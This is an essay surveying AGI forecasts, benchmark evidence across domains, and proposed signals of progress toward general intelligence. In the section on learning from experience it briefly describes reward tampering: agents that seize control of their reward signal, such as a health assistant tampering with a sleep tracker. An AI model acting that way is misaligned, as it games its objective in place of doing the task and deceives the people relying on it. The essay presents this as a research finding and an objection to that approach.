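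| Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Every occupation fully automatable | AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

The dates span 70 years, but the definitions don't account for all of that, since different people answered at different times. Comparing dates from within one group is a safer way to judge the effect of a definition. Metaculus's forecasters gave dates four years apart for an easier and a harder test, which seems sensible.

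AI Impacts' respondents gave dates 56 years apart for machines doing every task and every occupation, which is much harder to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do nearly every occupation, and the two dates ought to be close together. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though it thinks the definitions and the wording of the questions contribute. In the 2023 round, with 2,778 researchers, the gap was 69 years (2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations). Perhaps people picture a surgeon or a judge when they read "occupation" and something much smaller when they read "task". Whatever the cause, a 56-year gap between nearly equivalent questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the date.

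The figures also depend on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment.

The results also depend on who answers. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. The answers date from December 2024, when the best model on the Epoch index was OpenAI's o1, about 20 points below Claude Fable 5. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence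 has moved closer in every round, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2059, 2047 and then 2042, so a survey taken today might well give an earlier date.

Even the form of the question can mislead. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions ask experts what their fellow panellists will say later. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after a critic objected. If every panellist gave rapid progress a 23% chance, they could all still expect the panel to agree in 2030 on whether it had happened.

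### An audit of the evidence

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. His record, frozen on August 12, 2026, covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections. He checked whether it could support the forecasts people make from it.

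Many forecasters treat computing power as the driver of progress. To estimate how time horizon grows with training compute, they need to know both for the same models. Costa found compute estimates for 43 systems and METR horizons for 26, but both for only seven. Companies with closed models mostly don't disclose training compute, and METR's published horizons covered none of the 35 open-weight models in his sample. Because the gaps depend on company policy, forecasters can't treat them as random.

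Costa also examined what happens when a benchmark changes, using seven models with results on both versions of METR's time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, a difference of one unit on the old version corresponded to 1.206 units on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Two models whose horizons differed eightfold on the old version would differ about twelvefold on the new one, and a doubling time of 120 days would become about 100 days with no change in the models. Seven models are too few to estimate this effect precisely, and he calculates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models.

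Of 71 quantitative findings in the record, 52 came from METR's programme. Costa does not fault METR, whose openness about its limitations made much of the audit possible. But 52 results from one set of tasks, graded in one way, can all share the same error, and they don't replace replication by other groups.

His figures come from a sample he chose for an analysis of compute and time horizons, so METR was bound to feature heavily. The Epoch index draws on a far wider set of tests. The shortage of compute data also doesn't affect forecasts that only plot scores against release dates, and he accepts that these can be useful. But his point about changing benchmarks applies to nearly everyone, because the scales are reset or extended just as the models improve.

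Costa does not want forecasters to wait for perfect data, or to average everything into one "AGI score". He asks them to publish six things with any date:

- the exact target, and the population it refers to
- the benchmark and its version, with the method for linking it to earlier versions
- the model, harness, tools, grader and computing budget
- the data that connect the driver of progress to the outcome, and how the forecast handles missing data
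- where the results come from, how far they depend on one another, and whether anyone has replicated them
- a test of the method on past data, fixed in advance

The January 2029 date meets the first of these requirements, because 100% on the AGI Score is a stated target, but it meets hardly any of the others. Graders may use different tests each time, so there is no fixed version to link to. GPT-5 answered in its "Auto" mode, which sets how long the model reasons, so its computing budget varied from question to question. The trend is based on two models graded by a single team, and two scores leave no earlier data to test it on.

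## Which areas of AI research are closest to general intelligence?

An area of AI research can be close to general intelligence because its systems already perform near the human level, or because its methods are the most likely to produce a system that can also do everything else. In 1997 computer chess was the closest area by the first measure, but its methods led to little beyond better chess programs.

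### Mathematics

Mathematics is the area where AI has most plausibly reached the human level. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath consists of original problems from most major branches of mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model taking the test can run code and must submit an answer that a computer can check.

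FrontierMath's hardest problems form Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. But in June 2026, before Astra took the test, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, so even a perfect mathematician might have scored well below 100% on the earlier version.

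OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the original Tier 4 problems, so its models' scores could be contaminated. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld, so access to the solutions doesn't seem to have helped that model, though the comparison doesn't cover later ones.

Human scores on FrontierMath are available only for the easier tiers. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at MIT in which about forty strong undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours and internet access to work on 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, while 35% were solved by at least one team.

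The 23 problems were unrepresentative of the benchmark. After reweighting them by difficulty, Epoch AI estimated the human baseline for the whole benchmark at between 30% and 50%. But the same reweighting gives o4-mini about 37%, and it actually scored 19% on the whole benchmark. If the method overestimates human scores as much as it overestimates o4-mini's, the human range would be more like 15% to 27%. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on these tiers, which is at or above the human baseline by either estimate.

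Mathematicians also work on problems whose answers nobody knows. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests AI systems on 68 open questions associated with Paul Erdős. The systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The human score on a list of unsolved problems is zero by construction, so Astra's result doesn't mean that AI is 97 points below people.

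Company announcements describe more dramatic results. *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 question about prime numbers, that he had worked on with Claude. The Lean version ran to more than 17 million lines. Andrew Sutherland of MIT then reported that several independent programs had accepted the proof and that it proved the right statement. Other specialists were still reconstructing the argument in ordinary mathematical language.

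AI can produce an achievement like this and still score 3% because company announcements show what it can do at its best, while the benchmark estimates how often it succeeds alone on a small budget. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, point out that companies announce successes and not failures, often don't disclose the cost, and may have had mathematicians guiding the model.

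People are still better than AI at explaining mathematics to other people. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes complaints that AI companies are publishing papers that human readers can barely understand. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution. The FrontierMath benchmark checks only the answer, so a poor explanation would not lower the score.

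Mathematicians have nonetheless adopted the tools quickly. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Coding

Coding is probably the next closest area, but its best-known test, SWE-bench Verified, is no longer informative. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a fix, and the tester runs the project's own tests on it. gentic.news, a site that tracks AI agents, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%.

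In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who fixed every bug correctly but didn't know what the faulty tests required might therefore score only about 84%. A model that scores 88.6% may have guessed those requirements or remembered them. Either way, the extra points are poor evidence that it programs better than a model that scores 84%.

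Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a newer benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%. These scores rank the models, but without a human score on the same tasks, they don't show how far the models are from human performance. METR's time horizons are still the most direct comparison with programmers, but METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well.

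Anthropic also reports an experiment in which an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system from scratch. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself or other agents for eight days. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and file storage. Hardly any programmer could do this alone in eight days. But Anthropic chose which experiment to publicise, and a working prototype is easier to produce than software that thousands of people can rely on.

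Whether mathematics or coding ranks higher also depends on the company. On Epoch AI's index, Astra scores 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 leads in software with 167. Most generations of Claude models have been relatively good at software and relatively bad at mathematics. So which area is closest to the human level depends partly on what each developer has chosen to work on.

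### Computer use

In computer use, an AI operates ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. On the original OSWorld benchmark, people completed 72.4% of the tasks. About ten models had passed the human score by the time gentic.news listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.8%.

The tasks in the original OSWorld were short, so *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) introduced a harder version with 108 workflows from everyday and professional life. The median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per workflow, compared with about 30 per task in the original.

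Epoch AI notes that OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks each have many checkpoints, has two scoring rules. The binary score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes per task. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for Astra on the tasks that work without internet access. An agent could get that score by completing 72.6% of the tasks and failing every checkpoint in the rest, which would make its binary score 72.6% as well. It could also get it by passing nearly three quarters of the checkpoints in every task without finishing any, which would make its binary score zero.

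The better rule depends on who finishes the work. A mostly complete spreadsheet saves time for a clerk who checks it and fills in what is missing. But if the agent sends payments by itself, one missed checkpoint could mean it used the wrong account number.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because the tests can differ. OpenAI says that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading when it reported on Fable 5.1. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) repeats Anthropic's figure of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, but that score is on a later version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1, so it doesn't establish a 17-point lead over Astra.

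The human time of 1.6 hours is a useful reference, but it doesn't show how often people succeed. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 75, so AI is already faster than people at this work, though probably less dependable. The earlier agents that Yuan and colleagues tested could handle buttons, menus and code. According to *OSWorld2.0*, they failed because they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work.

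### Visual and spatial reasoning

AI was much weaker with images than with text in 2025, when GPT-5 got four of the ten points for visual processing on the AGI Score. OpenAI's results suggest that this is changing quickly:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right spot on a screenshot (ScreenSpot-Pro) | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| Computer-aided design (BenchCAD) | 83.3% | 95.9% |
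| Reading printed string quartets (1 is a perfect transcription) | 0.19 | 0.84 |

OpenAI gives no human scores for these tasks. A professional copyist would presumably score very close to 1 on the string quartets and still make far fewer mistakes than Astra. But Sol could barely read the music, which shows how fast a gap in perception can close once developers work on it.

Reading a page and reasoning about space are different abilities. Someone furnishing a room has to picture whether the door will still open, and transcribing text accurately doesn't help with that. Success at ARC-AGI-3 shows that Astra can reason about movement on a flat grid, but it is weaker evidence about solid objects. The Remote Labor Index includes floor plans and 3D models, but its projects require so many other skills that a failed project doesn't show which skill was missing. A better comparison would give people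 and models the same private set of folding and rotation problems.

### Memory and continual learning

Models now have an excellent memory for what is in their context window. OpenAI tests this by placing eight similar requests in a long conversation and asking for the response to a particular one. Astra scored 96.3% on conversations of roughly 500,000 to a million tokens. A million tokens is about the length of eight novels, and no ordinary reader could do this after reading eight novels once.

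The context window eventually fills up, though, and a new conversation starts without its contents. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in its coding tool Codex that lets the model keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows. The model can then find out why a repair failed yesterday, but the feature doesn't make it better at repairs in general, the way a year of practice would improve a mechanic.

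Continual learning is that second ability. It is hard to add to a neural network because training on new material can damage what the network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model that learned one customer's accounting system might get worse at using other customers' systems. Epoch AI's board-game test in July 2026 suggested that models still struggle to learn from experience, and a game covers only a small part of what an employee learns over months. Burnell and colleagues list learning among the abilities for which good benchmarks are largely missing. Continual learning therefore looks furthest from the human level, though its distance is also among the least well measured.

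### Robotics

In November 2026 PYMNTS reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a working factory, but it means one failure in 25. If a person sorting 500 parts makes two mistakes, the robot makes ten times as many. (The person's error rate is invented, since the report gives none.)

Sorting parts is also a single task. RoboDojo tests a wider range of tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on it, compared with 29.8% for Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times. Fable 5.2 is a general model, yet it outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says its skill extends to tasks it was never explicitly trained on.

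Nothing wears out or spills in a simulator, so even a score of 100% on RoboDojo would not show that a robot could clean an unfamiliar kitchen. Anyone who can hold a cup can do most household tasks after one explanation, so the human baseline is very high and very easy to measure. Robots are probably much further from that baseline than AI systems are from the level of professional mathematicians in mathematics.

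### Social reasoning

Burnell and colleagues also found few good tests of social reasoning. GPT-5 passed the AGI Score's items on what other people know. In a typical item of this kind, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look. But the psychological literature contains many versions of this story, so a model may recognise it.

Ordinary social skill is harder to grade. A manager has to notice when a colleague who says they're fine is unhappy, decide whether to bring it up, and deal with the result for months. Judges may disagree about the right response, and the consequences of a wrong one can take weeks to appear.

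*OSWorld2.0* provides a little evidence about social reasoning in real work. Knowing when to interrupt somebody with a question is a social skill, and the agents tended to guess instead of asking. OpenAI says that Astra is better at this and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. It supports the claim with selected examples, so how far AI is from general intelligence in social reasoning remains unknown.

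### What looked promising in 2013

Judging which methods might lead to generality is harder than comparing scores, and older predictions are a reason for caution. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI interviewed Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist who worked on theoretical agents like AIXI, in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). Orseau called reinforcement learning "very promising for AGI". He said most of its researchers were not aiming at AGI but were looking for the most general methods that were still practical.

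He also thought that approximating AIXI was a very plausible route. He was wary of cognitive architectures, which are hand-designed models of how the parts of a mind fit together, because nobody could tell whether such a design would keep working by itself for decades.

Orseau then listed other methods that might be pushed towards AGI, including genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, and inductive logic programming, which infers logical rules from examples. He said "let's get bold" before adding recurrent deep neural networks, which he thought would probably need some extra short-term memory.

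A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The networks that succeeded were mostly transformers, which can use any word in the context window directly. Developers trained them to predict the next token in enormous collections of text. Knowing a great deal about people and mathematics helps in predicting the last line of a detective story or the next step of a proof, so one simple objective produced a broad range of abilities.

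Reinforcement learning came afterwards. The developer gives the language model a problem, lets it try many times, and rewards the attempts that reach a correct answer. This would hardly work from scratch, because a program that typed random characters would never produce a proof or earn a reward. A language model already succeeds occasionally, and the training makes those successes more frequent. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages of training have begun to use more computing power than the original prediction stage.

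Orseau was therefore largely right about reinforcement learning and deep networks, although he didn't foresee the step that made them work together. Approximating AIXI contributed much less. Genewein and colleagues, who include Orseau, Hutter and Legg, write that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Recurrence may return, since they mention it as one way to give models almost unlimited context.

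This history also helps explain why mathematics and coding are ahead. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, so a developer can reward millions of attempts. Judging whether a model has handled an unhappy colleague well takes longer. In a newsletter from May 2026, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham argued that benchmark designers can no longer make a test that uses only text, takes little time and is easy to grade, but on which human experts still beat AI.

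### Four programmes for the next step

Genewein and colleagues see a relatively broad consensus that current methods are not enough for human-level AGI. They list memory, continual learning and robust decisions in interactive environments among the missing capabilities. Researchers disagree about how to develop them.

The case for scaling is that models have improved predictably as developers added data, parameters and computing power. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use more computation keep beating methods built on human insight. If learning and planning are both kinds of search, more computation means more search. But Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails on nearly all realistic problems, and even in chess. The breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. High-quality text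 may also run out later this decade, and training a model on its own output can degrade the model.

**Learning from experience.** David Silver and Sutton proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over long periods, with rewards that come from the world. For example, a health assistant could be rewarded when its user sleeps better. Such an agent would produce its own data and could discover things that no person has written down. However, these rewards take longer to arrive. A model can attempt a thousand proofs in an afternoon, but it has to wait months to learn whether its advice improved someone's health.

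Orseau's own work suggests a deeper objection, because he and Mark Ring showed in 2011 that some advanced agents would seize control of their reward signal instead of doing the task. The health assistant, for example, might tamper with the sleep tracker. Orseau preferred agents that seek knowledge, since an agent can't fool itself with information it already has. However, an early version could mistake noise for information and watch television static forever.

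**World models.** A world model predicts how a situation will change after an action, so an agent can use it to test plans before acting. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, argues that systems must learn such models from observation, mostly of video and the physical world, because text leaves out too much of what a child knows about objects. Agents with learned models have done well at board games and video games. Orseau similarly said in 2013 that an agent must learn how to model its environment.

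Researchers disagree about whether this requires a new kind of system. Genewein and colleagues allow that world models may emerge in existing systems. Fable 5.2's result on RoboDojo supports this, since a general model beat most of the specialised systems at controlling a simulated robot. LeCun could reply that the simulation is still far simpler than a kitchen, and a robot in a real kitchen would be a fairer test of his view.

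**Continual learning.** Advocates of continual learning think a model should keep changing after its release. Some would update its parameters as it works, while others would leave the parameters fixed and improve its notes and search. The second approach is safer and already exists in products like Codex. It may be enough for many jobs, but notes are a slow way to learn a skill like riding a bicycle.

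Companies are already combining the four programmes. Continual learning seems the most important at present, because memory storage was the only domain in which GPT-5 scored zero, and newer models have closed several of GPT-5's other gaps. This assumes that general intelligence requires learning on the job. Under OpenAI's definition, a developer could in principle train the model on every job in advance instead.

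### How the definition changes the order

Each definition measures intelligence differently, so the ranking of the areas depends on which definition is used. The table is a rough ranking based on the evidence above, and the positions of robotics and social reasoning are the least certain.

| Definition | Nearest the human level | In between | Furthest away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No ranking, because each field has a tiny weight and nobody has a human score | – | – |
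| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Unfamiliar games and visual puzzles | Mathematics and coding, where models have had enormous practice | Skills that take people months to learn |
| Profile of abilities (AGI Score) | Mathematics, reading and writing | Visual and spatial reasoning | Long-term memory storage (robotics doesn't count) |
| Work done on a computer | Coding | Computer use | Long projects that depend on colleagues and clients (mathematics counts for little, since few jobs consist of it) |
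| All paid work, including physical jobs | Coding | Computer use | Robotics and care work |

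## What signals would show progress toward general intelligence?

Chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s, but AGI did not follow. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues had written that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser collected both remarks as a lesson in humility.

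Newell's group recognized that they might be wrong because there might be a trick to chess, a device that would be to thought what the wheel is to the leg. It would be very effective and perhaps very simple, but it would not help anyone understand how people think. They saw no sign of such a trick, but searching millions of positions a second turned out to be one.

Muehlhauser's other example is Google's self-driving car. Google's engineers removed much of the uncertainty of driving by mapping the roads beforehand. Muehlhauser thinks that as an AI scientist in the 1960s, he might have mistaken such a car for a sign that AGI had arrived, because a driver has to act alone, at high speed, in a complicated and uncertain world.

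Both predictions are based on how people do the task. People use general abilities to play chess and to drive, so the forecaster concludes that only a general machine could do either. That follows only if no specialized method would work, and failing to think of one is weak evidence that none exists. Sceptics can make the opposite error of dismissing a real advance, since they can nearly always find something in a successful machine's method to call a trick. A signal is therefore much more useful if people agree beforehand on what would count.

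### A forecast from 2011

On the last day of 2011, Shane Legg, by then a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He expected it to have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all learnt rather than programmed, and to solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

| Ability on Legg's list | Learnt by the end of 2019? | Later evidence |
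|---|---|---|
| Vision | Yes, in networks that label images | GPT-6 Astra transcribes printed music |
| Sound | Yes, in speech recognition | GPT-5 transcribes speech well but is weak on rhythm |
| Movement | Yes, in individual robots and simulations | Claude Fable 5.2 scores 64.9% with a simulated two-armed robot |
| Language | Yes, in basic form | GPT-5 gets full marks for reading and writing |
| Simple new problems | Hardly: the best ARC entry of 2020 solved about 20% of the tasks, using operations that people had written | GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar games |

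Legg had forecast a single system, but by the deadline most of the abilities existed in separate programs. DeepMind's Gato came closer in 2022, with one network that could play video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, although it could not hear. Legg roughly predicted what was coming, but his date was at least two years too early.

His forecast for human-level AGI was a log-normal distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the later side. It had its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028, or 13 and 16 years after he wrote. The date by which he considered AGI 50% likely (the median) lies between them:

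median = (peak × mean²)^(1/3) = (13 × 16²)^(1/3) ≈ 15 years

That is about the end of 2026, and the curve reaches 90% in about 2036. In a 2011 interview, he gave somewhat different figures: a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

Legg has hardly changed his dates since. In his 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave the same peak and mean, and said that sceptics would deny that AGI had happened when it did. TIME reports that he first made the prediction while working as a software engineer, after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil. In September 2026 he said it was premature to declare AGI achieved, but he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

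Shane Legg's forecast is now for "minimal" AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI, which could develop new scientific theories, three to six years later. The consistency of his forecast doesn't make it accurate. Because he gives a probability of 50%, neither outcome in 2028 would show that he was wrong, but if there were still no AGI in 2036, that would count heavily against his 2011 curve.

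The interviewer also asked Legg for a milestone that would indicate human-level AI was within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 meet part of this description. The model learned dozens of unfamiliar games, but from simple grids, and the scores don't show whether playing one game helped it with the next.

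### Choosing the warning signs in advance

In a 2020 article, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed looking for early warning signs in AI, like the canaries coal miners used to detect bad air. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reprints the article in full with objections.

Etzioni proposed four "canaries," signs that would appear before human-level AI. He ruled out the Turing test because a machine that passed it would already be at the human level. He also ruled out success at games such as Go, because people had done most of the work of framing the problem and designing the solution.

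| Canary | What Etzioni required | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | Turning a goal into learning targets, collecting data and using feedback, without people framing the problem | Partly met: agents run experiments, but people still set the priorities |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving | Partly met: driverless taxis operate in limited areas |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, considering complications and consulting colleagues, across unanticipated cases | Unclear: good answers to medical questions cover only a slice of the job |
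| Limited Turing test | A substantive dialogue on a rich topic | Met |

The conversation canary was the first to collapse, and it did so quickly. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa couldn't answer, which he took as a sign that it couldn't work out whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag. According to a comment under the *Response*, OpenAI's GPT-2 had already raised the best language-model score on such puzzles from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. Current chatbots solve these puzzles easily.

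Whether self-driving cars have reached "human-level" driving depends on whether the term means driving as safely as a person on chosen streets or driving anywhere a person can. Careful mapping, the special method that misled Muehlhauser's imaginary scientist, helps a company meet the first standard without meeting the second.

Etzioni expected that after a canary collapsed, there would be ample time to design off-switches and set limits before human-level AI arrived. The *Response* replies that nobody knows how long preparation will take, so waiting for a sign that human-level AI is near makes little sense. It also criticizes Etzioni for relying on intuition to choose the canaries.

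Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a method for choosing them, which they first published in 2021. It has three steps:

1. Ask experts about the limits of current systems, and turn each limit into a milestone. Machine learning researchers describe the methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack.
2. Have the experts draw arrows between milestones, where an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B.
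3. Pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that blocks the way to an important later milestone. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method for AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically relevant tasks. The milestones came from interviews with 25 experts in fields including computer science and neuroscience, but the two researchers drew the arrows themselves and called the map far from definitive. It produced three canaries:

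- **Disentangled representations.** The system separates an input into abstract parts that it can recombine, much as algebra lets *x* stand for any number. They expected this to support grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory.** The system stores knowledge and reuses it, which they expected to unlock continual learning and the revision of old interpretations.
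- **Positing unobservables.** The system uses concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

There is good evidence for the last of these. GPT-5 passed tests about what other people know, and Astra inferred the hidden rules and goals of games. AI systems still mostly lack flexible memory. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis listed continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he says today's AI has a "goldfish brain".

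Disentangled representations are harder to check because they are inside the system, but we can check the abilities they should unlock. Models are now excellent at grammar and mathematics but lack flexible memory. They may have disentangled representations but need something else as well for flexible memory, or they may have learned grammar and mathematics without such representations. Either way, the map needs redrawing. Being able to find such errors is an advantage of a map over a list chosen by intuition, which has no arrows to test.

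### Five tests of a signal

The failures so far, together with the disputes over recent benchmarks, suggest what to ask of a signal:

- **Novelty.** The task should be new to the system. Google's cars already had the map.
- **Little practice.** The system should not have trained on thousands of similar tasks, as models probably had for ARC-AGI-1 and 2.
- **Transfer.** Skill gained in one domain should help in another. Deep Blue's chess helped it with nothing else.
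- **Retention.** What the system learns should still be there days later, after other work. GPT-5 started afresh in each session.
- **Stability across harnesses.** The result should survive a change in the software around the model. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 moved by 37 points.

The "coffee test" from Ben Goertzel and colleagues, which MIRI describes, shows how the five signals fit together. A robot goes into an average American house and works out how to make coffee, including finding the machine and understanding its buttons. An unfamiliar house is somewhat novel, but a company could train the robot in ten thousand simulated kitchens, so a tester should also ask how much practice it had. She could then ask it to do the laundry, to test for transfer, and return a week later to see whether it makes coffee faster than it did the first time.

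Goertzel also suggested that a robot should enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. This tests retention much better, because later courses build on earlier ones over several years. It is a weaker test of handling novelty, since the contents of most degrees are already in the training data.

### A general factor in AI scores

If models that do better than their rivals on one test also tend to do better on others, AI may be developing something like the general ability that psychologists find in people. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. At one, each benchmark measures a separate ability, so a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on another. At the other, a single ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common, and the remaining variation in scores is noise.

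Many researchers look for a general factor by calculating the first principal component. This is the weighted average of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, its share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

When five tests all correlate with each other at 0.71, the first principal component explains 77% of the variance in scores. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would still explain 20%. This minimum depends on the number of tests, so results from different numbers of tests are not directly comparable. In people, the share is typically 40–60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

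An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), looked for the factors behind scores on a large collection of language tasks. It found correlated factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modeling rather than a single factor, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size.

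Later studies found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac reported it in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found it in Danish-language tasks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found it in ten widely used benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the main factor |
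|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* | – | 8 | 75% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, raw scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |

The adjustment in the last row matters because newer models, trained with more data and computing power, do better at nearly everything. Their scores would rise together even if the abilities had nothing else in common. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's deviation from it. The correlations fell but did not disappear, so release date doesn't fully explain the shared factor. The factor could still reflect how much each company spent on training.

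Ilić and Gignac planned to fit AI models' test scores to a hierarchy of abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but this gave impossible results. A single factor also fitted poorly, so they used a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. They suggested that the general factor might reflect achievement rather than intelligence, since the tests mostly measure what a model has already learned.

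The factor also leaves out any ability that all the models lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If every model in a sample scored zero on a memory test, the test would contribute nothing to the factor because the scores would not vary. The other benchmarks could still correlate almost perfectly, even though no model could store new memories. A group of AGIs that all had perfect scores would have no general factor, because their scores would not differ.

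For the same reason, a weaker factor isn't necessarily a bad sign. Krakauer divided the models by period and found that the factor's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models appeared. He thinks AI is becoming more diverse rather than converging on a single general ability. But the 64% figure comes from only four models on four tests, and he says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. Random scores for a sample that size would give a share of roughly 60% on average.

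The general factor is a weak signal by the five tests. The benchmarks are public and developers optimise for them, so we can't be sure that the tasks are new to a model or that it has had little practice at them. The studies don't measure retention. Correlation also doesn't establish transfer, because a company that trains a model on mathematics and law together will raise both scores even if neither subject helps the other.

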